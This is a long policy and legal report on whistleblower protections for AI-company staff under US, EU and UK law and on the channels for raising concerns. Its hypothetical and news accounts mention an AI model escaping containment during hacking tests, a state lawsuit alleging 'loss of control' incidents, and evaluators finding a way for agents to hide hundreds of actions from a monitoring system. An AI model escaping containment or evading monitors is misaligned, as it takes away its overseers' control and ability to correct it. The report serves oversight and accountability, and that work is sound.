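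The engineer's warning fits two items on the list, since the model would carry out a cyberattack and escape its developer's control. But the harm would be too small, because her estimate of $40 million is 4 per cent of the property threshold and nobody is likely to be hurt. For the warning to qualify, she would need reason to believe that the model could spread much further than one company.

The other kind of protected report concerns a violation of SB 53 itself and has no such threshold. Sayidali and colleagues overlook this second route when they write that the law protects safety disclosures only where the risk is catastrophic, although their description is accurate for reports of dangers. SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover models that the company uses internally,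 including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

If the engineer's employer has promised in its framework to isolate models during hacking tests, and she has reason to believe that it does not, she can report a violation of state law without having to show that 50 people could die. A colleague outside the risk team could report the same violation under section 1102.5. The company might answer that its promise covered only catastrophic risks and that this test posed none, so the exact wording of the framework matters.

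The two statutes also differ on who may receive the report. SB 53 lists the state's Attorney General, federal authorities, a supervisor, and another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't list the California Office of Emergency Services, although developers must send their incident reports there. An employee who reports a violation to that office would rely on section 1102.5, which covers reports to any government agency.

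### New York and Illinois

New York has protected reports of danger in private companies since January 2022, when an amendment to section 740 of its Labor Law took effect. The section covers current and former employees, and individual contractors who work for the business. They may report a practice that they reasonably believe violates the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can report it to a supervisor or to a public body, which includes Congress, state agencies and the police. Before going to a public body, they must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer. The exceptions include imminent and serious danger, and a reasonable fear that the employer will destroy evidence.

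Illinois has a danger test similar to New York's, although Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the exception among states that protect mostly reports of violations. Since January 2025, the Illinois Whistleblower Act has covered reports of activities that pose "a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety", as LawAI quotes it. The employee must believe in good faith that the activity poses such a danger, and may report it to a supervisor, a senior officer or a government agency.

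The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers government employees, so courts have some experience with it. In the leading case, the chief of the US Park Police told a newspaper that staff shortages endangered the public. The federal appeals court asked how likely the harm was, how soon it might occur and how serious it would be. In 2010 it accepted that she had met the test by warning of too few patrols and more accidents on a busy parkway. State courts do not have to follow that reading, but they may find it persuasive.

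By these criteria, "our models are getting too good at hacking" is probably too vague. The engineer can address likelihood and timing by naming the flaw, the model and the date of the test. She will have more trouble with the nature of the harm, because both state laws protect warnings about danger to health or safety, and a break-in at a software company mainly threatens property and privacy. If the servers ran a hospital's patient monitors, a warning about the same dollar amount of damage would fit much better.

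New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes safety and reporting duties on large frontier developers but, unlike SB 53, has no whistleblower section. It still helps employees indirectly, because section 740 already allows them to report violations of law, and a breach of the RAISE Act will be one. Employees who report a breach will not have to argue about whether the danger is substantial or specific.

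Illinois SB 315, the state's frontier safety law, should have the same effect for reports made under the Illinois Whistleblower Act once the relevant duty applies. An employee in Illinois should check both statutes, because a right to report a developer's breach is of little use before the developer has to comply.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers more people than any of the US laws above, including employees, self-employed contractors, volunteers, trainees, shareholders, job applicants and former workers. To be protected, they need reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true when they reported it and that it concerned a breach covered by the Directive. The Directive also covers breaches that have not happened but are very likely to, so it can protect someone who warns in advance.

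The EU's AI Act extends the Directive to cover reports of infringements of the Act from 2 August 2026. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online channel for reports in November 2025. People who used it in the first months were protected only if their report also concerned a subject the Directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection. The channel accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to a model provider. An engineer in San Francisco can use it, but would have difficulty enforcing European employment protection against a dismissal in California.

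The Directive protects a report of danger only if it concerns a breach of EU law. Under the AI Act, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks. But the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. An employer would use that exemption against an engineer who warned about an unreleased model. She could reply that the Act's duties for the riskiest models include evaluating them before release. Case law has not settled the point.

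EU countries apply the Directive through their own laws, which may add protections. Ireland, where several US technology companies have their European headquarters, also protects reports that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, even if no one has broken the law.

The UK has had a similar rule since its Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998, which added whistleblower protection to the Employment Rights Act. The protection covers employees and many agency workers and contractors. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing, including a criminal offence, a breach of a legal obligation and danger to any individual's health or safety. Wrongdoing that is likely to happen in future also counts. An amendment in force since April 2026 added sexual harassment to the list.

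British law sets stricter conditions for disclosures to a regulator than for those to an employer, and stricter ones still for disclosures to the press. To tell their employer, workers need only the reasonable belief just described. To tell a regulator on the government's list of "prescribed persons", they must also reasonably believe that the matter falls within that regulator's remit and that the information is substantially true. Disclosures to the press must meet further conditions, including being reasonable in the circumstances. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, is a research body and not a regulator, so workers would need to check the list to know whether a report to it counts as one to a prescribed person.

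A Google DeepMind engineer in London with the same warning could say that someone's safety was likely to be endangered, if she had reason to think so, or that the company was likely to breach a legal duty. If the only risk were that another company would lose money, she would have to identify a legal duty her own company was likely to breach.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792, with five senators from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide from retaliation by whoever pays them for their work. It would not cover unpaid advisers, although Wilson and colleagues think an ideal law should. It would protect an outside evaluator's employees from retaliation by the evaluator, but probably not from retaliation by a developer that ended the evaluator's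 access.

The bill covers three subjects:

- a lapse in security that could allow someone to acquire state-of-the-art AI technology "by theft or other means";
- a violation of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

A reasonable belief is enough for each of them. Reports can go to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the Attorney General, members and committees of Congress, supervisors, and others in the company with authority to act. Bullock and Arnold note that the bill would not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups, and probably would not protect reports of "highly speculative future harms". AIWI wants the bill to cover public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

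The third subject would do the most to protect reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal. However, the bill protects reports of a *failure to respond* to a danger, and may not protect reports of the danger itself. An employee who raises a problem before anyone has had a chance to fix it might not yet have a failure to report. The engineer has a stronger case because her manager heard the warning and decided to go ahead. Her report might also fall under the first subject if the flaw that lets the model out could let somebody take a copy of it.

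S. 1792 also does not settle whether an employee is protected if she reveals a trade secret while reporting a danger that breaks no law. The bill protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity only for reporting a suspected violation of law. The company could therefore argue that her disclosure was unlawful and lost the bill's protection. She could reasonably answer that a confidential report to a regulator does not harm the company's legitimate interests.

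None of this is law yet. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote in support of the bill to the chair of the Senate's Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, which has jurisdiction over it. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). By 26 November the House version, H.R. 3460, had not reached a markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

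In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons introduced nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill. Congress treats that bill as one it must pass, so it attracts sponsors whose own bills have stalled. S. 1792 already covers independent contractors in its definitions, although Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment improves on it by adding contractors.

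They describe the amendment as introduced, not as adopted. The House and Senate were still negotiating the defence bill when Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* appeared, and there was no final text at the start of December. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the AI provisions lawmakers were then trying to add concerned chip exports. An employee can't count on the whistleblower amendment unless it appears in the defence bill that the president signs.

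### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, which included whistleblower protections. They then split it into separate bills. The bill on the most powerful models, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), it would make developers publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review.

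After the Hugging Face breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked for language on containing AI systems, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). A federal duty to contain models under test would help the engineer considerably, even if the law didn't mention whistleblowers, because her warning would then concern a possible violation of federal law, which California's section 1102.5 already lets her report.

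Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, but only those that happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", as Broadband Breakfast notes. A company could argue that an escape during a hacking test was exempt, and an employee who reported the company for staying silent might find that it had broken no rule.

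Obernolte told an industry conference in September that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a combined bill ready for a floor vote in December. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan has since been rewriting the bill and may go ahead without him. She published a summary of her version on 19 November, but there was still no bill text by the 26th.

Anthropic has shared a draft AI safety bill with members of Congress, who are not obliged to introduce it. The bill would require testing, published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The law firm calls it an early, private draft and does not describe the whistleblower terms, so its account does not show which employees or reports the bill would cover.

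Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers while Donald Trump remains president. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan bills but describes the scope and timing of any laws as uncertain.

### Would federal law displace the state protections?

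Congress can preempt, or override, state law, but S. 1792 contains no clause that does so. If it passed in its current form, an employee in New York could probably rely on both the new law and section 740.

The FRONTIER Act is a greater threat to state protections. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Saxena, Trahan's office said the proposal would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft does exempt several kinds of general statute. Trahan now wants to keep state laws that protect people better and override only the weaker ones. Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, also says he would reject a bill that stops states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones. Anthropic's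 draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

None of these descriptions lists whistleblower protection among the subjects that states could no longer regulate. Section 1102.5, section 740 and the Illinois Whistleblower Act are employment laws that apply across industries, and they would probably remain in force. SB 53's whistleblower section is at greater risk because it is part of a law about frontier AI.

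Even if that section survived, it could become much less useful. It protects reports that a developer has violated SB 53's other rules, so if Congress replaced those rules, employees would have few violations left to report under it. They could still report violations of the federal replacement under section 1102.5, provided that the replacement contained real duties. A federal law that replaced California's duties with weaker ones would reduce what employees can safely report, even if it never mentioned whistleblowers.

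### The engineer's warning under each law

In each state, EU or UK row below, she works in that jurisdiction. In every row, her employer is private, the model is unreleased, and the expected loss is $40 million with no injuries.

| Law | Does it cover her? | Does it cover the warning? | Who may receive it | How sure she must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | No; yes at a listed company | Only if it concerns fraud or an SEC rule | Supervisor, internal investigator, federal agency, Congress | Reasonable belief |
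| Dodd-Frank | Yes, once she reports to the SEC | Only if it concerns securities law | SEC | Reasonable belief |
| California section 1102.5 | Yes | Only if she can point to a violation, such as a breach of the safety framework | Supervisor, colleague with authority to act, any government agency | Reasonable cause to believe |
| California SB 53 | Yes, because containment is her job | Not as a danger of this size; yes as a breach of SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authority, supervisor, covered colleague with authority to act | Reasonable cause to believe |
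| New York section 740 | Yes | Doubtful without a danger to health or safety; from January 2027, yes as a breach of the RAISE Act | Supervisor; public body, usually after telling the employer | Reasonable belief |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Yes | Doubtful without a danger to health or safety; yes as a breach of SB 315 once the duty applies | Supervisor, senior officer, government agency | Good-faith belief |
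| EU Directive with the AI Act | Yes | Unsettled, because the model is not on the market | Company channel, national authority, AI Office; the public in limited cases | Reasonable grounds |
| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | Yes | Only if an offence, a breach of a legal duty or danger to a person is likely | Employer, lawyer, prescribed regulator; others on stricter conditions | Reasonable belief, and more outside the company |
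| S. 1792 (not law) | Yes | Probably, since her manager failed to act, if the danger reaches public safety or national security | Supervisor, colleague with authority to act, regulator, law enforcement, Congress | Reasonable belief |
| FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft (not law) | No protection today | A federal containment duty would make the warning reportable in California | Not settled | Not settled |

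In December 2026, her best chance in San Francisco is to match the flaw to a promise in the company's own safety framework, because both California statutes then help her. Otherwise, the danger she is warning about is too small for SB 53 and falls short of the illegality that section 1102.5 requires.

Small changes in the facts can change whether the law protects her. If the servers belonged to a hospital and a dozen patients could be hurt, she would have a good case in New York, Illinois and the UK, but a dozen injuries would still be far below the threshold in California's SB 53. If she were a contractor, New York's law would still cover her, but neither California statute would. And if she sent the warning to METR or a newspaper instead of an agency, none of the US laws in the table would clearly protect her, however good her evidence.

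## Choosing where to raise a concern

The engineer in San Francisco knows which recipients the law recognises, but not which of them could stop the hacking test or how quickly. If the test is on Thursday, the head of her department can cancel it with one message, while an agency may need weeks just to assign her complaint to someone.

Most people raise their concerns inside the company first. Four of the six named cases in AIWI's collection began with an internal report. The exceptions are Kokotajlo and Frances Haugen, who took Facebook's internal research to the press and to regulators.

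### A manager

A report to a manager is never anonymous, but it can lead to action the same day. The manager can delay a test, assign someone to fix a flaw or take the problem to an executive.

Raising a concern with a manager tends to fail when the manager is responsible for the launch that the report would delay, or is the subject of the report. William Huesman, a former Google Cloud director, claims in a 2025 lawsuit that his supervisor "undermined, marginalized and ultimately blacklisted" him after he reported the supervisor for misconduct, including drunkenness at work. Google had not commented when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, recorded the case in its winter 2025 index.

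A sympathetic manager may also be unable to fix the problem. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, had first told his bosses about his worries, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*. He thought the whole industry was moving too fast, and no manager at one company could have changed that.

### The internal hotline

A hotline is a phone number or web form, often run by a contractor, that passes reports to the company's legal, compliance or personnel staff. Those staff can open an investigation and question people the reporter could not.

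Hotlines usually accept anonymous reports, but the content can still identify the sender. If information tenting means that only twelve people know how the test environment works, a report about its proxy has twelve possible authors. The engineer has already complained to her manager under her own name, so an anonymous report would not hide her identity.

California's SB 53 has set a minimum for these channels since January 2026. Developers that must publish a safety framework must also let covered employees anonymously report catastrophic dangers and breaches of the law. The table compares that minimum with what OpenAI and Anthropic have said publicly. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, and Transformer reviewed it a year later. The Anthropic column describes the company's promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for severe risks, as it stood in 2025.

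| | SB 53 minimum | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Staff responsible for critical safety risks | Employees | Staff, on breaches of the framework |
| Anonymity | Required | Anonymous hotline | Anonymous reports accepted |
| Who investigates | Left to the company | Channels run through the legal team | The officer in charge of the framework; board members if the report concerns that officer |
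| Honest mistakes | A good-faith belief is enough | Little detail on protections | General promise of no retaliation |
| Reporting of outcomes | Monthly update to the reporter, quarterly report to officers and directors | No commitment to public statistics | Regular updates to the board |

Transformer objects to OpenAI's policy mainly because the lawyers who receive a report would also have to defend the company against it. Anthropic's arrangement has a similar weakness because the officer who runs the framework also receives complaints about it, but staff can bypass that officer.

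Anthropic had not published its full whistleblowing policy by November 2025, when it answered a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute (2025). Asked why, Anthropic pointed to a page on its website and said it expected to publish more soon. In December Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to publish the policy, which would make it the second major developer to do so. Alphabet and Meta did not answer Transformer's questions about publishing theirs. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives publishing such a policy and reminding staff of it every year as an example of a healthy risk culture.

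A good policy also does little for staff who have never heard of it. Many of the current and former insiders AIWI has interviewed did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One felt uneasy even asking about it, and another expected subtle consequences for using it, though not dismissal. AIWI has not published how many people gave each answer, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblower organisation may be warier of their employer than most.

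### What the records of the companies show

The Future of Life Institute's index describes how each developer has treated staff who object. It reports that Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024. This is better evidence about Anthropic than the guess Mowshowitz's correspondent made two months earlier. The index also lists several prominent dismissals at Google DeepMind, which the company often framed as security or academic disputes, and confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses at Meta that the US labour board ruled illegal. A British member of parliament has said that Wynn-Williams faces a $50,000 fine each time she breaches the order against disparaging Meta. Meta says she signed the agreement voluntarily.

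The index found no publicly reported whistleblower or retaliation incident at OpenAI or Anthropic between its summer and winter 2025 editions. It found none at all at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai. The lack of reports there may mean that staff are treated well, or that they do not dare to speak and the press could not report it if they did. In the index's one Chinese case, an Alibaba employee accused her manager and a client of sexual assault. She went public after the company ignored her internal complaints, and Alibaba then dismissed the manager. Three months later it dismissed her too, along with ten colleagues who had publicised the case.

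AIWI's collection shows more whistleblowing at OpenAI. AIWI found more than 70 cases and began with those about AI safety or frontier developers. It has published 22 so far: the six named cases, which go back to 2018, and 16 anonymous ones from March 2025 to February 2026. Six of the anonymous cases involve OpenAI and five involve xAI. AIWI invited the named whistleblowers to check their stories, but not all replied.

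The two records disagree partly because they count different things. AIWI treats an anonymous disclosure to the press as a case, while the Future of Life Institute looked for known incidents involving whistleblowers or retaliation. OpenAI has more staff than most of its rivals and more reporters covering it, so its problems are more likely to become public. AIWI's counts therefore do not show that OpenAI is six times as bad as a company with one case.

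The anonymous cases include a failure of internal reporting. According to AIWI, xAI's safety team warned the company about exposure to child sexual abuse material, and the company did not act. AIWI did not ask xAI for its account.

### The board

Directors can overrule an executive, hire outside investigators and replace the chief executive, so they are the natural recipients of a report about senior management. But most of what they know about the company comes from that management, and a director who receives a letter may hand it to the company's lawyers with the sender's name on it. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring companies to send hotline reports to the directors every quarter and to withhold each report from any officer or director accused in it.

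There is little record of how this route works. In 2024 a Microsoft software engineer, Shane Jones, told both the board and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, that an image generator was producing violent pictures alongside images of children. According to *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025), Microsoft allegedly kept marketing it without significant changes, but AIWI records the outcome as "changes to product". Both could be right if the changes were small. Jones still works at Microsoft, according to AIWI, so his case is one of the milder ones.

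In the summer of 2026, the OpenAI safety researcher Mikita Balesni discussed a proposal with a board member and a senior executive, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. He wanted AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. OpenAI later dismissed him and two colleagues over their contact with an outside researcher, though the two sides dispute the reasons. In October the three wrote to the board to urge the company to work with external safety organisations.

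### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator is an independent organisation that a developer allows to examine its models or practices. Its staff can understand a technical warning and often test it, but they cannot order the developer to do anything. No US whistleblower statute clearly protects employees who report to evaluators, so what employees may tell them depends on the developer's permission.

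Evaluators traditionally worked under restrictive terms. METR (2026) states at the start of its June report on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post because OpenAI had given METR sensitive information. If an employee had told METR something alarming during that work, METR could not have published it without OpenAI's approval.

**METR at Anthropic.** On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company laptops, office space and internal tools. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and METR may publish its findings without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details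 of model architecture. METR may disclose what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. It excludes some categories, including model architectures, which it considers likely to leak. The exclusion would not cover the engineer's warning about a network proxy. An employee who feared that a new design would hide a model's reasoning would have more trouble, because they would not be allowed to describe the design. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed had raised this kind of concern inside the company.

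These terms apply only to METR. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator, and those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish. An employee should therefore find out an evaluator's tier before deciding what to tell the evaluator.

In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and their company-issued devices stayed in the building. Among other flaws, they found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators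 find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

The public got a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. The agreement barred the evaluators from independently disclosing the redactions, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI removed source code or an embarrassing result.

**OpenAI's embedded assessors.** In September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's terms matter most to an employee with a concern because they govern conversations with staff. Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public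 Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI would therefore learn that an employee outside the approved group had tried to talk to them.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may ask for confidential material to be removed, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. He welcomes the programme but argues that it falls well short of Altman's promise. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, and none of the assessors can read the company's Slack.

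OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list, and the company has a process for issuing statements about what assessors learn informally. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) adds that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for security, intellectual property or technical reasons. Some limits are reasonable, since an assessor could carry secrets to the next client. But requiring assessors to report who contacted them protects few secrets that a promise of confidentiality would not, and it discourages the people who know what to examine from speaking to them.

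A company's permission to talk also protects an employee less than a legal right to talk. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face hack. He told the Journal that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties, and he wants clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Until such rules exist, an employee would be wise to get the company's permission in writing, including which subjects it covers.

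Evaluators can also lose information by accident. In August METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in 2026. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and someone later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes neither incident exposed anything sensitive.

### Regulators

Unlike an evaluator, a regulator or attorney general can demand documents, sue, and seek fines or court orders. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face hack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A state that is already suing can obtain internal records through the court, so telling it which records to request may help as much as handing over a copied file, and put the insider at less risk.

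Rules on anonymity vary by agency. The SEC accepts anonymous tips and will pay an award to an anonymous person who acts through a lawyer. The EU's AI Office also accepts anonymous reports. But an agency that takes a case to court may need a witness, and its questions to the company can reveal what it has heard.

Agencies are slow, and each can act only within its remit. It is also hard to tell whether a particular report led to action. Lukasz Krupski, who worked for Tesla in Norway, reported safety problems internally in 2021 and then outside the company. AIWI lists the recall of two million vehicles among the outcomes of his case. The US road safety agency had opened its own investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system in 2021, so the recall might have happened without him.

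### Legislators

Members of Congress and their staff can write to a company, call a hearing, subpoena witnesses through a committee or draft a law. They cannot order a company to postpone a test. Their offices usually keep sources confidential, but more from custom than legal duty, and a public letter that repeats a detail from an internal document may identify the source.

Companies are more likely to cooperate with legislators who use or threaten a subpoena. When Senator Grassley wrote his letter, OpenAI had not produced the agreements his staff had requested in July 2024. In October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives to a New York City Council hearing after the speaker's office warned that it could subpoena them. SpaceX's AI unit did not comply, and the speaker, Julie Menin, planned to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena against it, according to The Business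 Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*.

Raising a concern with legislators may not lead to a new law, even if they listen. One recent Congress considered more than 150 AI bills, and none became law, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

### The press

A journalist can publicize a danger within days, even one that no law forbids. Good reporters protect their sources, and many US states let them refuse to name sources in court, though no federal statute does. The bigger risk to a source usually comes from the company's own access logs and message records, which may identify the source even if the reporter reveals nothing.

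Publicity does not guarantee a response either. In July 2025, insiders gave Business Insider documents about Project Skippy. xAI had asked more than 200 employees to film their faces and conversations for the project, to train its model Grok. Staff worried about consent forms that gave the company permanent rights to the recordings. According to the Future of Life Institute, neither xAI nor Elon Musk had commented publicly by late 2025.

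A press report can also hurt people who had nothing to do with it. After The Information described the design of an OpenAI model on 1 September 2026, OpenAI opened the leak investigation that ended in the three dismissals. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

### Resigning in public: Jacob Coxon

Someone who resigns in public gives up their job, so the employer can no longer fire them. They also lose access to new information, so their warning can use only what they already know.

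Coxon, then 27, had studied mathematics at Cambridge and traded commodities before he joined OpenAI in 2023. He worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model. In 2026 he moved to Anthropic because he thought it was more open about safety. Mint dates the move to May, but International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* reports that he was at OpenAI until July.

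METR's report on the Hugging Face hack alarmed him. He raised his concerns at Anthropic and considered a safety role there, but decided that even safety work would make him "complicit in the race". He also talked to Kokotajlo, who told him that quitting was the right decision.

On 8 September he announced his resignation in a thread on X. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and wrote that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The thread drew nearly 76 million views within hours and more than 100 million within days.

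Colleagues who had kept their jobs backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligent systems safe. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that concern tends to increase with seniority. By Thursday, Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google, two more safety researchers, had resigned, according to Mint's *'They want to slow down'*.

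The News International credits Hubinger's support with making Congress listen to Coxon after it had ignored earlier warnings. That is plausible, since a company cannot easily dismiss a former employee as a crank when its own head of alignment agrees with him. It also helped that the hack was fresh in lawmakers' minds.

Politicians from both parties reacted to the thread. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called it "highly concerning", and Republican Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special House session on AI. But much of the legislation that appeared to follow was already under way. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said in July that he had been working on his bill with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar "for quite a while". A House group also proposed mandatory security audits that month, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers'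 safety warnings* (2026). California's governor signed a law on AI auditors the day after Coxon resigned, too soon for Coxon to have caused it.

The developers moved faster than Congress. Days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Altman agreed. That proposal led to METR's new access at Anthropic. Coxon may have sped this up, but the hack had already put pressure on Amodei and Altman.

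Coxon's advice to lawmakers was milder than his thread. He suggested on NBC that Congress let the leading companies regulate themselves while it worked out a longer-term way to slow them down, because he believed the companies' leaders wanted to slow down.

On 5 October he testified before the New York City Council at Menin's request. "We do not know how to control any AI system yet," he told the members. The council was considering a "kill switch" for rogue systems. He thought it might help in the short term, but he wanted a slowdown in building frontier models. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified by video, as did representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. One of Menin's bills would give whistleblowers who report violations by AI companies a share of the fines the city recovers.

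Coxon took less legal risk than someone who publishes documents. His widely quoted statements were mostly opinions and contained no technical secrets. His remark that senior people express fear in private was riskier, because a broad confidentiality agreement could cover what colleagues say at work. But suing over the remark would have drawn more attention to it. An engineer whose warning depends on a particular test result would take more legal risk by making it public.

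### Signing together: "Pacing the Frontier"

In the summer of 2026, before Coxon resigned, staff at several major developers signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". It called for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up, according to the Hindustan Times.

A collective letter protects people mainly because punishing everyone who signs it would harm the company. A company can replace one researcher in a month, but if it dismisses forty, it may lose the team that its next model depends on. Signatories at rival companies add protection because no single employer controls them all. A letter also shows hesitant colleagues that they are not alone. According to AIWI, Google employees acted together in 2018 when Jack Poulson objected to a planned product that he feared would serve authoritarian surveillance, and the company dropped it.

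Signing with colleagues gives only partial protection, because a company that won't dismiss forty people can still use the list of names to single out one. Signing anonymously avoids that but weakens the letter, because readers cannot check who is behind it. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, had signed the letter. The company and Wang disagree about why she lost her job, but neither gives the letter as the reason in their accounts in the Journal.

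US labour law may give employees who sign an open letter a little protection. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over their working conditions, with or without a union, though it excludes supervisors. Signatories could not count on that law if the letter only demanded slowing AI for the sake of the public, because that demand has little to do with pay and hours. They would have a better argument if the letter also asked for protection for staff who raise safety concerns.

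### Suchir Balaji

Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher, publicly argued in October 2024 that the company had broken copyright law by training ChatGPT on other people's work. OpenAI maintains that the law permits training on publicly available material as fair use. According to Cortese and colleagues, he was reportedly preparing to testify in the New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI.

He died in San Francisco in November 2024, aged 26. The city's medical examiner ruled the death a suicide, and the police said they had found no evidence of foul play. His parents dispute that he killed himself. They commissioned a private autopsy and went to court to obtain the city's records.

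Cortese and colleagues comment that the circumstances raised concerns about the pressure on people who challenge powerful companies. The medical examiner ruled on how he died and did not connect his death with OpenAI or the lawsuit.

### Where insiders can get help

A lawyer is usually the safest first person to tell. Conversations with a lawyer are privileged, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act's immunity can cover trade secrets disclosed in them. The employee should have their own lawyer, because the company's lawyers represent the company.

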